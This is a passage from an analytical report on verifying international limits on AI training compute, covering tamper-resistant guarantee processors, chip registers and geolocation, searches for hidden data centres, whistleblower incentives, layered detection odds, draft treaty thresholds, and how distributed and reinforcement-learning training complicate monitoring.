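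A hidden flaw added at the factory is more dangerous, because it could affect a whole production run and leave no sign of tampering. Scher and Thiergart point out that both sides would need to trust everyone in the supply chain, including Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel. Modern chips are so complex that such a flaw is hard to find. Processors with published designs are easier to examine, but they are much slower than the best AI chips.

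Devices that respond to tampering will also sometimes give false alerts. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare ones could disrupt a large cluster. If each chip's enclosure gave a false alert once in 100 years on average, a 100-day run on 29,000 chips would still have about 79 of them. That might be tolerable if each alert only deleted some keys and prompted an inspection, but much less so if the chip destroyed itself, which is one of the responses researchers have considered.

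Enclosures would also have to release the heat from a chip that uses hundreds of watts, and they would stop the operator's technicians from making ordinary repairs. Designers have little experience to build on, because most work on tamper protection has been for small devices that produce little heat, such as smart cards.

### A separate processor to guard the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) combines these parts in a design called flexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure contains the AI chip, its memory and a second, much simpler computer called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor.

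A check on a training threshold would work roughly like this:

1. Each guarantee processor keeps a count of the operations that its AI chip performs for a training run.
2. The processors exchange signed and encrypted messages, so that they can add up the counts from thousands of chips without counting anything twice.
3. They compare the total with the threshold and issue a signed statement, such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP".
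4. The verifier checks the signature. It doesn't learn the exact total or anything else about the model.

If someone tries to open the enclosure, a circuit wipes the secrets, including the key that signs the statements. It can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This partly addresses the operator's fear of a hidden off-switch.

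The design would be public, so both sides could study it and take finished devices apart to check whether they match it. This is much more realistic for a small guarantee processor than for the AI chip beside it.

FlexHEG devices could only produce statements, or they could also enforce rules by refusing to run certain jobs. The chip's owner, one government, or a group of governments that have to agree could set those rules. Petrie and colleagues treat this flexibility as the main advantage, since the parties to an agreement could respond to new dangers without replacing the hardware.

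The processor can't detect what people will do with a result. A program that searches software for security flaws looks the same whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them. It is also unclear how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through a second processor. This matters because large training runs depend on very fast communication.

Two other designs make different compromises. One spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the AI chip itself, each able to disable part of it. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, blocks this small may not leave enough room for protection against physical attacks. The other design adapts the counters that chips already have. It is the cheapest of the three and the easiest to cheat, so it suits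 a national regulator overseeing cooperative companies better than a treaty between rivals.

### What existed by late 2026

Nvidia's H100, which is already on sale, has some of the parts, including secure boot, a key added during manufacture and the ability to sign reports about its own firmware. It also supports confidential computing, which protects data while the chip is working on it, so that a cloud company can't read its customers' data. Nvidia designed these features to protect customers from each other and from the cloud company. But a treaty would use them against the chip's owner, who has physical access and plenty of time. Monfared and colleagues cite researchers who broke Nvidia's protection at low cost, and note that Nvidia explicitly excludes advanced physical attacks from what the protection is supposed to withstand.

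The meters and guarantee processors are much further from being ready. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated both as still needing research, with no working prototype of a meter secure enough for this purpose. It cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four. Work that began in 2026 would therefore produce widespread coverage between about 2031 and 2034. This is a serious drawback if an agreement is urgent, and every ordinary chip sold in the meantime adds to the number the scheme doesn't cover.

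Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider new chips, additions to existing machines, and changes to firmware or software. A simpler version, which could be ready sooner, might use the network card as the guarantee processor for a whole server and rely on locks, seals and cameras for physical protection. It would be less secure, but inspectors could use it to find its faults before anything important depended on it.

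Legislation has moved towards tracking chips rather than metering them. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual American defence bill. The bill includes the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling measure, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote, but AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days.

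*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Periodic visits to count the chips would qualify, so the mechanism need not be electronic. It has to show whether a chip has been illegally diverted but doesn't have to record what the chip computes.

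The debate over the bill is also a reason to be cautious about claims that a mechanism can't be built. The American semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, which Nvidia hadn't confirmed.

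### Letting out less information

A monitor that works as intended can still expose secrets, because the physical signals that help a verifier recognise training can also reveal a model's design. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which such leaks allowed others to recover a model's parameters or reconstruct users' text.

Fear of leaks could itself undermine an agreement to slow AI development. O'Gara and colleagues warn that developers who expect their discoveries to reach a competitor may work faster to stay ahead. Governments would probably be even more reluctant than companies to accept monitoring, because a comprehensive agreement would have to cover chips in military use.

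The verifier can reduce the risk by collecting less data. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier reduces the 50 million readings in each recording to one of three labels, and only the label matters for the agreement. Since the classifier hardly needed such fast sampling, a verifier could use a slower sensor that never captures the finest detail. This is safer than promising to delete the detail afterwards. But it doesn't guarantee privacy, because nobody has shown that the slower signal can't be used to steal secrets.

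The processing could also take place on the operator's site, in a sealed computer that receives the readings, calculates the label, erases the readings and sends out only the label. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* suggests that even a military data centre with no outside connections might take part, if nothing left it except short statements of compliance. The verifier would need to know that the sealed computer runs the agreed program, and the operator would need to know that it has no hidden way to send anything else, so signed firmware and a public design matter here too.

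The most restrictive output is a yes or no. One such answer a day comes to 365 bits a year, while a one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits. If the device sends its answers on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no information, it can't leak the model.

But yes-or-no answers can still reveal a lot if the verifier chooses the questions. Suppose it knows that a training run used between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, and it may ask whether the total was below any number it chooses. By halving the remaining range on a logarithmic scale each time, it could find the total to within half a percent after ten questions. An agreement therefore has to fix the questions in advance or limit their number.

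A plain answer is also hard to dispute if the device has already erased its readings. After a report of a violation, an innocent operator would have no evidence to defend itself, and the verifier couldn't tell a violation from a fault in the device. Keeping the encrypted readings for a limited time would help, provided that neither side could decrypt them alone.

### Structured transparency

Arrangements like these are examples of structured transparency, which lets someone learn an agreed fact without seeing all the data behind it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency (2020)* divides the problem into five parts and compares them with sending a letter. Each has a counterpart in compute monitoring:

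- Input privacy is the envelope. The readings produce an answer without the verifier seeing them.
- Output privacy means leaving sensitive details out of the letter. The verifier shouldn't be able to work backwards from the answer to the operator's secrets, as it could with ten well-chosen questions.
- Input verification is the sender's signature, which here shows that the readings came from the right chip.
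- Output verification is the wax seal. It shows that the agreed program produced the answer and that nobody changed it.
- Flow governance is a safe that only the recipient can open. In a treaty, it covers who may change the questions, the program or the list of people who see the answers.

Signed readings and sealed computers deal with the first four. The fifth is mostly political and carries most of the danger of abuse. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases (2023)* applies the framework to AI and adds that it could let small organisations audit information they aren't allowed to see. This could be useful in a treaty, because countries without large intelligence services could check the results themselves.

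Drexler's *Security without Dystopia* (2024) brings the idea to a wider audience. He thinks people too often assume they must choose between invasive surveillance and leaving themselves open to attack. Ben Garfinkel had also questioned this assumption in a 2018 talk. Drexler proposes combining controls that already exist separately. Systems can remove names, limit the number and type of questions, open records only for a certain period, or require several parties to use their keys together before anyone sees sensitive information.

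In his main domestic example, AI systems look for signs of bombings, hijackings or biological attacks inside a secure boundary. They can examine highly detailed data but can report only specific threats. Human investigators may ask a limited number of questions about a particular case. Strong evidence of a serious threat gives them access to more information, much as a subpoena would.

He also describes how hostile states have revealed selected facts to each other. The United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of missile sites, with limits on how often inspectors came and what they could see. They also exposed the contents of their missile silos to satellites, so each side could count the other's weapons while much else stayed secret.

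The approach suits chip monitoring, which the essay doesn't discuss, better than it suits Drexler's domestic example. Whether any run exceeded 10^26 FLOP is a narrow question with a definite answer. To find out whether anyone is planning an attack, a system has to read many innocent people's messages and decide what looks suspicious. Drexler's limits on reporting would protect those people only if the definition of a threat stayed narrow.

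His idea of unlocking more data when there is strong evidence also depends on the monitor's accuracy. If every flag in the earlier example of 10,000 jobs gave inspectors access to code, they would read the code of about 306 jobs that followed the rules to find about 10 that broke them. The verifier would need a stricter standard for unlocking data, such as repeated flags followed by a different kind of test.

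Drexler concedes that large systems of this kind will be complex, have more ways to fail as they grow, and have to earn people's trust. He suggests that openness about a system's design and operation can help build that trust. This is sensible, but openness works better for a meter than for a large AI model whose decisions even its developers can't fully explain.

### Could governments abuse the monitors?

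In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let government agencies listen if they established their legal authority. Officials said it would help them stop terrorists. Critics objected to its threat to privacy and its technical weaknesses, and few people used the chip. O'Gara and colleagues take this as a warning that the public will be suspicious of any similar plan for AI chips, and they consider that suspicion legitimate.

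They reply that monitoring can be much narrower this time. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a scheme limited to them would not cover phones and personal computers. They would also reserve monitoring for catastrophic risks, with public rules, judicial review and a reassessment at least once a year.

That small percentage of chips still poses a privacy risk, because it runs the chatbots to which people describe their illnesses, politics and private lives. A government that could inspect the work of a single data centre might learn about millions of people. How well their privacy is protected depends on what the monitor can measure. A power meter on a building can't pick out one user's conversation, but a guarantee processor handles everything that enters and leaves the chip.

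Petrie and colleagues admit that a worldwide scheme to control the use of compute would have "significant potential for abuse". They reply in part that governments determined to spy on their citizens already have the means. O'Gara and colleagues make a similar point about facial recognition and internet censorship, but say only that the additional harm is unclear. That seems the better judgement, since a government with many tools may still welcome another, especially if a treaty makes it respectable.

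Petrie and colleagues also argue that devices which verify but never enforce would give states no coercive power they don't already have. This is true of a device that can only report. But they suggest that guarantee processors might have to install an update about every three months or block the AI chip. Whoever signs the updates could then stop the chips by refusing to sign. A device without this rule would be safer from political pressure, but its operator could leave known security flaws in place. The verifier could instead treat an overdue update as a reason to inspect, which would avoid giving anyone the power to shut off the chips.

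For devices that do enforce rules, Petrie and colleagues would require several major states to approve any change, so that a single government couldn't ban its opponents' work or disable a rival's data centres. But if five states must all sign each update and chips stop working without one, any of the five can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Requiring only three signatures would let three allies impose rules on the other two. Petrie and colleagues' possible baseline rules include a set of permitted uses that no later vote can revoke, which is one way to limit the damage.

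Shared control does less to protect a government's own citizens. Rival states have good reason to stop each other from gaining a military advantage, but they may not care much if one of them uses the system against journalists at home, and they might even agree to approve each other's domestic uses. O'Gara and colleagues' domestic safeguards are supposed to prevent this, but they depend on independent courts and protected whistleblowers, which some of the most important parties to an agreement might not have.

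A few states, led by the United States, dominate the supply of advanced chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expects importing countries to also resist any system that lets those states disable the chips remotely. The comparison with nuclear inspections supports this objection, because the International Atomic Energy Agency works with its members' consent and can't switch off their reactors.

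Supporters can answer that refusing well-designed monitors won't necessarily prevent monitoring. If governments come to believe AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, Petrie and colleagues expect them to impose some kind of oversight anyway, and a public design under shared control would then be better than secret access for one intelligence agency. This is a good reason to develop privacy-preserving monitors early. It is a weaker reason to install devices that can also stop a chip, because a government that inherits them will have that power even if the danger turns out not to be real.

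## What else would an agreement need?

Sensors, records and signed readings only help at sites the verifier knows about. An operator could use every declared chip as declared and train the forbidden model in a hidden data centre. Suppose a verifier would catch 99% of violations at declared sites but has only a 30% chance of finding a hidden site. Anyone planning a violation would use a hidden site, so the real detection rate would be about 30%, even with a perfect workload classifier. Baker and colleagues make the more general point that a rational violator goes for the weakest part of the system, unless that route costs much more than the others.

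In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that a verifier can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if their owners work to conceal them. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would need 289 days to reach 10^26 FLOP but less than three days to reach 10^24.

### Registering the chips

An agreement would first need a register of AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that gives each country 120 days to register its chips' locations, serial numbers and connections. Countries would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving a chip. Broken chips would stay on the register until they were destroyed under supervision, so that an operator couldn't remove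 working chips by reporting them as scrap.

The verifier can compare the register with the sales records of chip and server manufacturers:

missing chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips registered

A company that bought 5,000 chips and registered 3,000 would have to explain the other 2,000. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this check to work well for new chips, because few factories make them. In the worst case, governments could halt production until they had a reliable way to track the chips.

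Older chips are harder to track. Epoch AI traced most of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to an owner, but it matched only about 15% of them, roughly 3 million, to specific buildings. It searched only for large sites, and a government with legal powers would do much better. Still, a 99% complete register would leave out about 200,000 chips. That many H100s, connected together, would perform 10^26 FLOP in two weeks.

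### Checking where a chip is

A chip can help to confirm its own location. As MIRI explains, several servers in known places contact the chip and time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back. So

maximum distance = 150 km × delay in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is less than 1,500 km away and can't be in mainland China. The operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer.

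This is enough to detect some smuggling, but not to identify the building a chip is in. A well-equipped state might also extract the chip's private key and have a computer in Singapore answer in its place. A chip that stops replying may be hidden, broken or switched off, so someone has to check in person.

Chips already in use would need new firmware, which their owners could decline to install. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling it with security updates, though they expect this to work mainly on individuals, not governments.

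The American Chip Security Act would accept periodic inspections, location signals, or a company's own statement, according to Newsroom America. Rehman objects that the March version doesn't require the inspections to be random or at short notice. She has a point, since a company that knew the date could move the chips to where they were supposed to be just for that day.

### Searching for hidden sites

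Governments can look for some undeclared sites without asking permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect violations, five of which need little or no cooperation from the suspected country.

| Method | What it might reveal | How an operator could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images | Cooling equipment and waste heat | Build underground, or pump the heat into a lake |
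| Electricity data | Heavy, steady demand | Put the data centre inside a power plant |
| Customs records | More imported chips than the declared sites need | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
| Financial records | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever an insider knows | Keep the team small and secretive |

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the cooling of a large site stands out. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

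Smaller sites lack this sign, and there are many more places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. These figures include only buildings that people already call data centres. In the United States alone, millions of commercial customers use about as much electricity as a site with 100 H100s.

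A steady electrical load doesn't prove that a site is doing AI work either, because cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and telephone exchanges also run around the clock. American officials have identified 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to every aluminium smelter, in case someone had turned one into a data centre. That is feasible for smelters, but inspectors couldn't also visit every large cold store.

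Customs records are the least convincing method on the list for China, the most important case. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country, which also makes some of its own AI chips. The records might still expose a smaller country that suddenly imported far more chips than its declared sites could use.

### Inspections and whistleblowers

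A visit can show whether a suspicious site holds a data centre, because racks of servers and their cooling are hard to mistake for anything else from the inside. The draft treaty requires a country to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a formal demand. Until then, other members may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, which would be difficult to remove unnoticed in a day. A container with 100 H100s could leave on a single lorry, so the searches matter most at the smallest sites.

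Insiders can direct inspectors to sites that satellites would miss. Wasil and colleagues suggest a programme modelled on that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result. Three people shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. Money may not be enough when the employer is a state that can stop its staff from contacting anyone. Wasil and colleagues therefore also suggest regular meetings between inspectors and employees, and the draft treaty adds asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

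The chance of a leak depends heavily on the number of people who know. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, without counting Microsoft's staff. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be

1 − 0.99^287 = 94%

With 20 people, the chance that at least one would talk would be 18%, and probably less, because a government would choose the 20 for their loyalty. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI could take over much of the engineering, leaving fewer people who might talk. This weakness is serious because AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code.

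### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues want verification to rest on several independent kinds of evidence, which they call layers:

1. Security features in the AI chips
2. Devices that record traffic between chips
3. External sensors, combined with repeating some of the declared work
4. Whistleblower programmes
5. Interviews with staff
6. National intelligence agencies

In principle, each layer could verify an agreement on its own, from checking declared work to uncovering hidden sites. Satellite images, inspections of suspected sites and workload classifiers are only supplements in this scheme, because each is either too limited or too easy to evade. They can still be useful in combination with the layers. For example, an operator who builds a data centre underwater to avoid satellites has to hire one of the few companies that know how, and one of its employees might reveal the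 site.

The technical layers deal with hidden sites by tracking chips from the factory onwards, or by using chips that won't work without permission. Neither method does much about the millions of ordinary chips already sold. Hidden sites that use those chips are the hardest problem, and the layers overlap least there. The verifier has to depend mostly on the three layers that involve people.

If layers fail independently, the chance that at least one of them catches a violation is

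1 − (1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂) × …

where *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are their separate detection rates. Suppose whistleblowers and interviews each catch 70% of violations. Together they would catch 91%.

But both layers can fail for the same reason. Suppose each layer catches 90% of violations by large teams but only 10% of those by small, carefully chosen teams. If three-quarters of violations involve large teams and the rest involve small ones, each layer still catches 70% overall, but together they catch 79% instead of 91%. They catch only 19% of violations by small teams, and this is the rate that matters because a government that understands this will always use a small team.

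Adding intelligence agencies with the same 10% chance of detecting a small team would raise the overall chance only to 27%. Adding a technical layer that caught 70% of violations, regardless of how many people took part, would raise it to 76%. The verifier should therefore look for layers with different weaknesses, even if each is unimpressive on its own. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get because nobody can run hundreds of secret national AI projects and count how many are discovered.

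### How much the proposed limits demand

The threshold determines how small a hidden site can be and still matter. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limits in the draft treaty with those in three other 2025 proposals: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The H100 equivalents for the last two proposals are based on an assumed 10^15 operations per second per chip.

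| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring from | Limits on groups of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence from 100 H100s, ban above 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence from 1,000 H100s, ban above 100,000 |

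Scher and colleagues work at MIRI, which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone, so they propose very low limits. Their ban starts below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model from 2024. They would also cap further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP, since nobody can recall models that are already public.

They chose 16 H100s because a group that size would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, even with 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. Few individuals own that many, since 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. They concede that finding every larger group would be difficult. They write that sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but sites with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find.

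Their timetable would have countries find the largest groups of chips first. The deadline is the first day for groups above 10,000 H100s, the tenth for those above 1,000, the hundredth for those above 100, and two years for the rest. A group of 1,000 would need 11.7 days to reach the banned amount of computation, shortly after its deadline. But a group of 9,000 has the same deadline and would need only 1.3 days, so an operator who started on the first day could finish several forbidden runs before anyone had to find the site.

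Better training methods would also weaken any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a job that once took 10,000 H100s would take about 370 after three years, far too few for a satellite to detect. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on more efficient training, training across scattered sites and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, and propose that American and Chinese officials interview people in the field and monitor where they work.

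This is much more intrusive than a meter on a power cable, and it has the same problem as Turchin's AI Police, which would mostly watch people. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given capability forever, and would use verification to give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences. Limits on chip manufacturing and expensive experiments could buy more time, but would have serious drawbacks. Extra time to prepare is worth little to someone who thinks no defence against superintelligence is possible, and most of the disagreement over research bans is about whether such a defence is possible.

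### Who decides, and what happens next

Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could examine the code and data under supervision. With inspectors checking these runs, a workload classifier would mainly need to show that chips declared for inference aren't being used for training. If the monitors couldn't provide enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. A poor monitor would therefore cost companies money, but it wouldn't necessarily make the agreement less safe.

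A more serious flaw in the inspection rules is that the United States or China could block a surprise inspection of its own territory. These inspections need the consent of the whole executive council, and the two countries are its first members. The draft also limits surprise inspections to 20 a year in each country. Both governments would keep their own intelligence operations, and a veto would look suspicious, but suspicion is weaker evidence than the findings of an inspection. The agreement probably needs some form of veto, because neither government is likely to accept a body that can overrule it. But the veto could be less damaging, for instance if it let a country delay an inspection but not prevent it.

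An agreement also has to specify what happens after an ambiguous result. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, closer monitoring, a temporary shutdown of the chips and finally partial penalties. In the draft treaty, a country under suspicion has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. With a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, five days is long enough for 10,000 H100s to complete four forbidden runs, by the authors' figures.

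### How soon could it work?

Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. Harack, Trager and colleagues are less optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They judge that nobody could verify detailed rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make this possible.

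The two assessments differ because they set different requirements. The treaty lets foreign inspectors into the building and requires shutting down whatever they can't verify. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that an agreement may have to cover this work without exposing its secrets. They also assume that training across many small sites will work almost as well as training at one, and that algorithms may improve quickly. They propose that each data centre commit to records of its work, which both sides would then test inside a neutral data centre that they build and guard together.

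The Oxford report doesn't depend on a particular training threshold. It compares types of agreement, and some need much less monitoring than a ban on large runs:

- States could verify a joint project with pooled resources today, much as they do in other international institutions.
- They could also verify transfers of chips or knowledge, provided the sender accepted the risk of later misuse.
- A system to detect and respond to AI emergencies in data centres isn't verifiable now and might be in five years.
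- Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain difficult to verify even then, because weapons move around and armies won't let rivals examine them.

Estimates of when the equipment could be ready depend mainly on whether it goes inside the AI chip. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort might design, build and install external devices within several months, while new security features in chips would take several years to spread. Scher and colleagues expect those features to take two to five years to develop, and another one or two years to add to existing chips. The estimate of several months seems optimistic for a worldwide system. Baker and colleagues calculate that precise measurements might require a sensor for every chip, or millions of devices, and Harack and colleagues themselves say the cost and difficulty of installing network devices on a large scale are still unknown.

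Replacing chips would be far more expensive than adding sensors. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion, or $30,000 each. At that price, replacing all 20 million frontier chips would cost about $600 billion. Baker and colleagues report only $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for the best-known design for adding guard devices to AI chips. According to MIRI, in-person inspections could begin almost immediately, so an early agreement would probably rely on inspectors first and add better equipment later.

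### Where governments stood in late 2026

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Countries might be able to agree on principles and begin inspections in that time, but they could hardly build the system that Harack and colleagues describe.

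Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) describes promises to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The signatories set no deadlines or common risk limits, and a compute monitor needs a limit to check against. The United States and China didn't sign, and every serious proposal for a training limit needs their participation.

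Confidential testing is further along in practice than chip monitoring. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test AI models using hardware that protects confidential data. Treaty inspectors could use the same technique to examine an operator's model without taking a copy, although the pilot didn't involve a hostile state.

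The Chip Security Act is the closest thing in American law to a chip register. It is part of a defence bill that also includes the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. According to AIAIAI.FYI, all three would restrict exports of chips or the machines that make them. The text that Rehman quotes applies only to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. It could help the United States find smuggled chips in China, but it would give China no information about the chips in American data centres.

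## Would AI built as many services be easier or harder to monitor?

The training limits in those proposals are based on the assumption that dangerous abilities first appear in large training runs. In Drexler's model, an ability might instead come from a collection of smaller, bounded services. He doesn't discuss what this means for a limit on compute, but his report contains premises for two opposite answers.

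One argument says that services would be easier to monitor:

1. A service has a stated task and a budget of time and computing, so a verifier can compare what it uses with what the operator declared.
2. Developers build and test a service before anyone uses it, and the released copy doesn't have to learn anything more.
3. New abilities therefore come from development, which a verifier can observe and a regulator can license.
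4. Ordinary use can then go on with little monitoring.

The opposite argument says that they would be harder to monitor:

1. Many groups do AI research, so a verifier has many places to watch.
2. A narrow service needs less training than a general model, so each run may stay below the threshold.
3. People can combine existing services to do something that none of them could do alone, without training anything.
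4. A dangerous ability might therefore appear even though every operator kept to the limit.

The arguments conflict most directly over whether new abilities require training. In late 2026, the most advanced models still seem to depend on very large training runs, which helps the verifier. But people can also get new and dangerous results from models that are already trained.

### How spread out is AI research?

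In section 33 of his report, Drexler argues that no single system will contain most of the world's AI ability. Developers can run the same software many times, with different training data and for different purposes, so every system will exist alongside others of similar ability. This makes monitoring harder for a verifier who hopes to guard only one building. But Drexler also expects competitive AI work to require large-scale computing, which compute verification tracks.

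Section 34 adds that automated research could be concentrated in a few groups or spread across many. Automation probably increases the advantage of companies with their own tools and a lot of hardware, and if progress becomes very fast, one group could get far ahead. The research tasks would be much the same either way. Thousands of services might therefore come from only three companies, and the number of developers matters more to a verifier than the number of services.

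So far the hardware is concentrated. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. A verifier has the best chance of finding runs of this size.

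Small runs are more useful for adapting a model that someone else has trained. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes two language models adapted to Cantonese in about 2,000 GPU-hours. On H100s at full speed, that would be about 7 × 10^21 operations, less than the 10^22 at which the strictest proposed treaty starts to require approval. The premise about small runs is therefore right for specialised services, but those services usually start from a general model that took far more compute to train.

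Drexler also suggests that policymakers might want to divide complementary abilities among organisations, so that they depend on each other and can see each other's work. This could help a verifier. If one company trained a general model, another adapted it and a third ran it, each would have records of what it received from the others, and all three would have to agree on a lie to hide something. But the leading laboratories mostly do all three steps themselves, and would give up a valuable advantage by dividing them.

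### One run on many sites

A single developer can also divide one training run among distant sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats this as the strongest argument against compute monitoring, and warns that large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. It cites start-ups that trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes one such run, in which the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes.

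In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes from simulations that developers could exceed several existing or proposed thresholds using groups of chips too small to require registration, although the cost rises steeply for the largest runs. He recommends registering groups of chips by memory as well as speed, because a site with little memory can't hold a large model. He would combine this with chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and searches of financial records.

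*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers, though a competent operator might hide them. Governments could also require monitoring of smaller groups of chips, but this would bring many more small operators into the system. All these problems would arise with one giant model too, but many services would make them worse, mainly by giving more organisations an ordinary reason to own modest numbers of chips.

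### Training that looks like inference

Reinforcement learning weakens the premise that development is separate from use, because the model must generate the attempts it learns from. These attempts soon go out of date as the model changes, so it must keep generating new ones. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that generating them uses the same inference software as serving customers.

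Generation can take up most of a reinforcement learning run. In the main stage of reinforcement learning for the Cantonese models, it took 81% of a typical step's time for the smaller model and 87% for the larger. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation uses 70% of computing resources when attempts can be up to 16,000 tokens long, and that one round typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for a model with 32 billion parameters. A workload classifier would therefore count most of such a run as inference.

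The error is smaller if the rule counts operations rather than chip-hours. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, so if the developer trains once on every token generated, generation accounts for only 25% of the operations. It can still take 80% of the time, because the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. A verifier who counted only the training phase would miss a quarter of the operations, or more if the developer discarded many attempts without training on them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to changing the parameters, with specific exceptions. That would presumably include the computation used to generate the attempts.

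The movement of parameters might reveal such a run. Chips that serve customers can use the same parameters for weeks, but chips that generate attempts need new ones after each update. The first stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* spent 15% of its time for the smaller model and 5% for the larger on preparing for generation, which included transferring new parameters. A verifier who recorded traffic between chips could look for these transfers, and the slow connections that Scher and Thiergart propose would hinder them. Neither measure would work if the operator trained the model and generated the attempts inside the same small group of chips.

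### New abilities from finished models

A model can also do more if its users let it compute for longer, for example to write out a long chain of reasoning or try many solutions. A team of agents that plan, carry out and criticise each other's work uses more inference but requires no further training.

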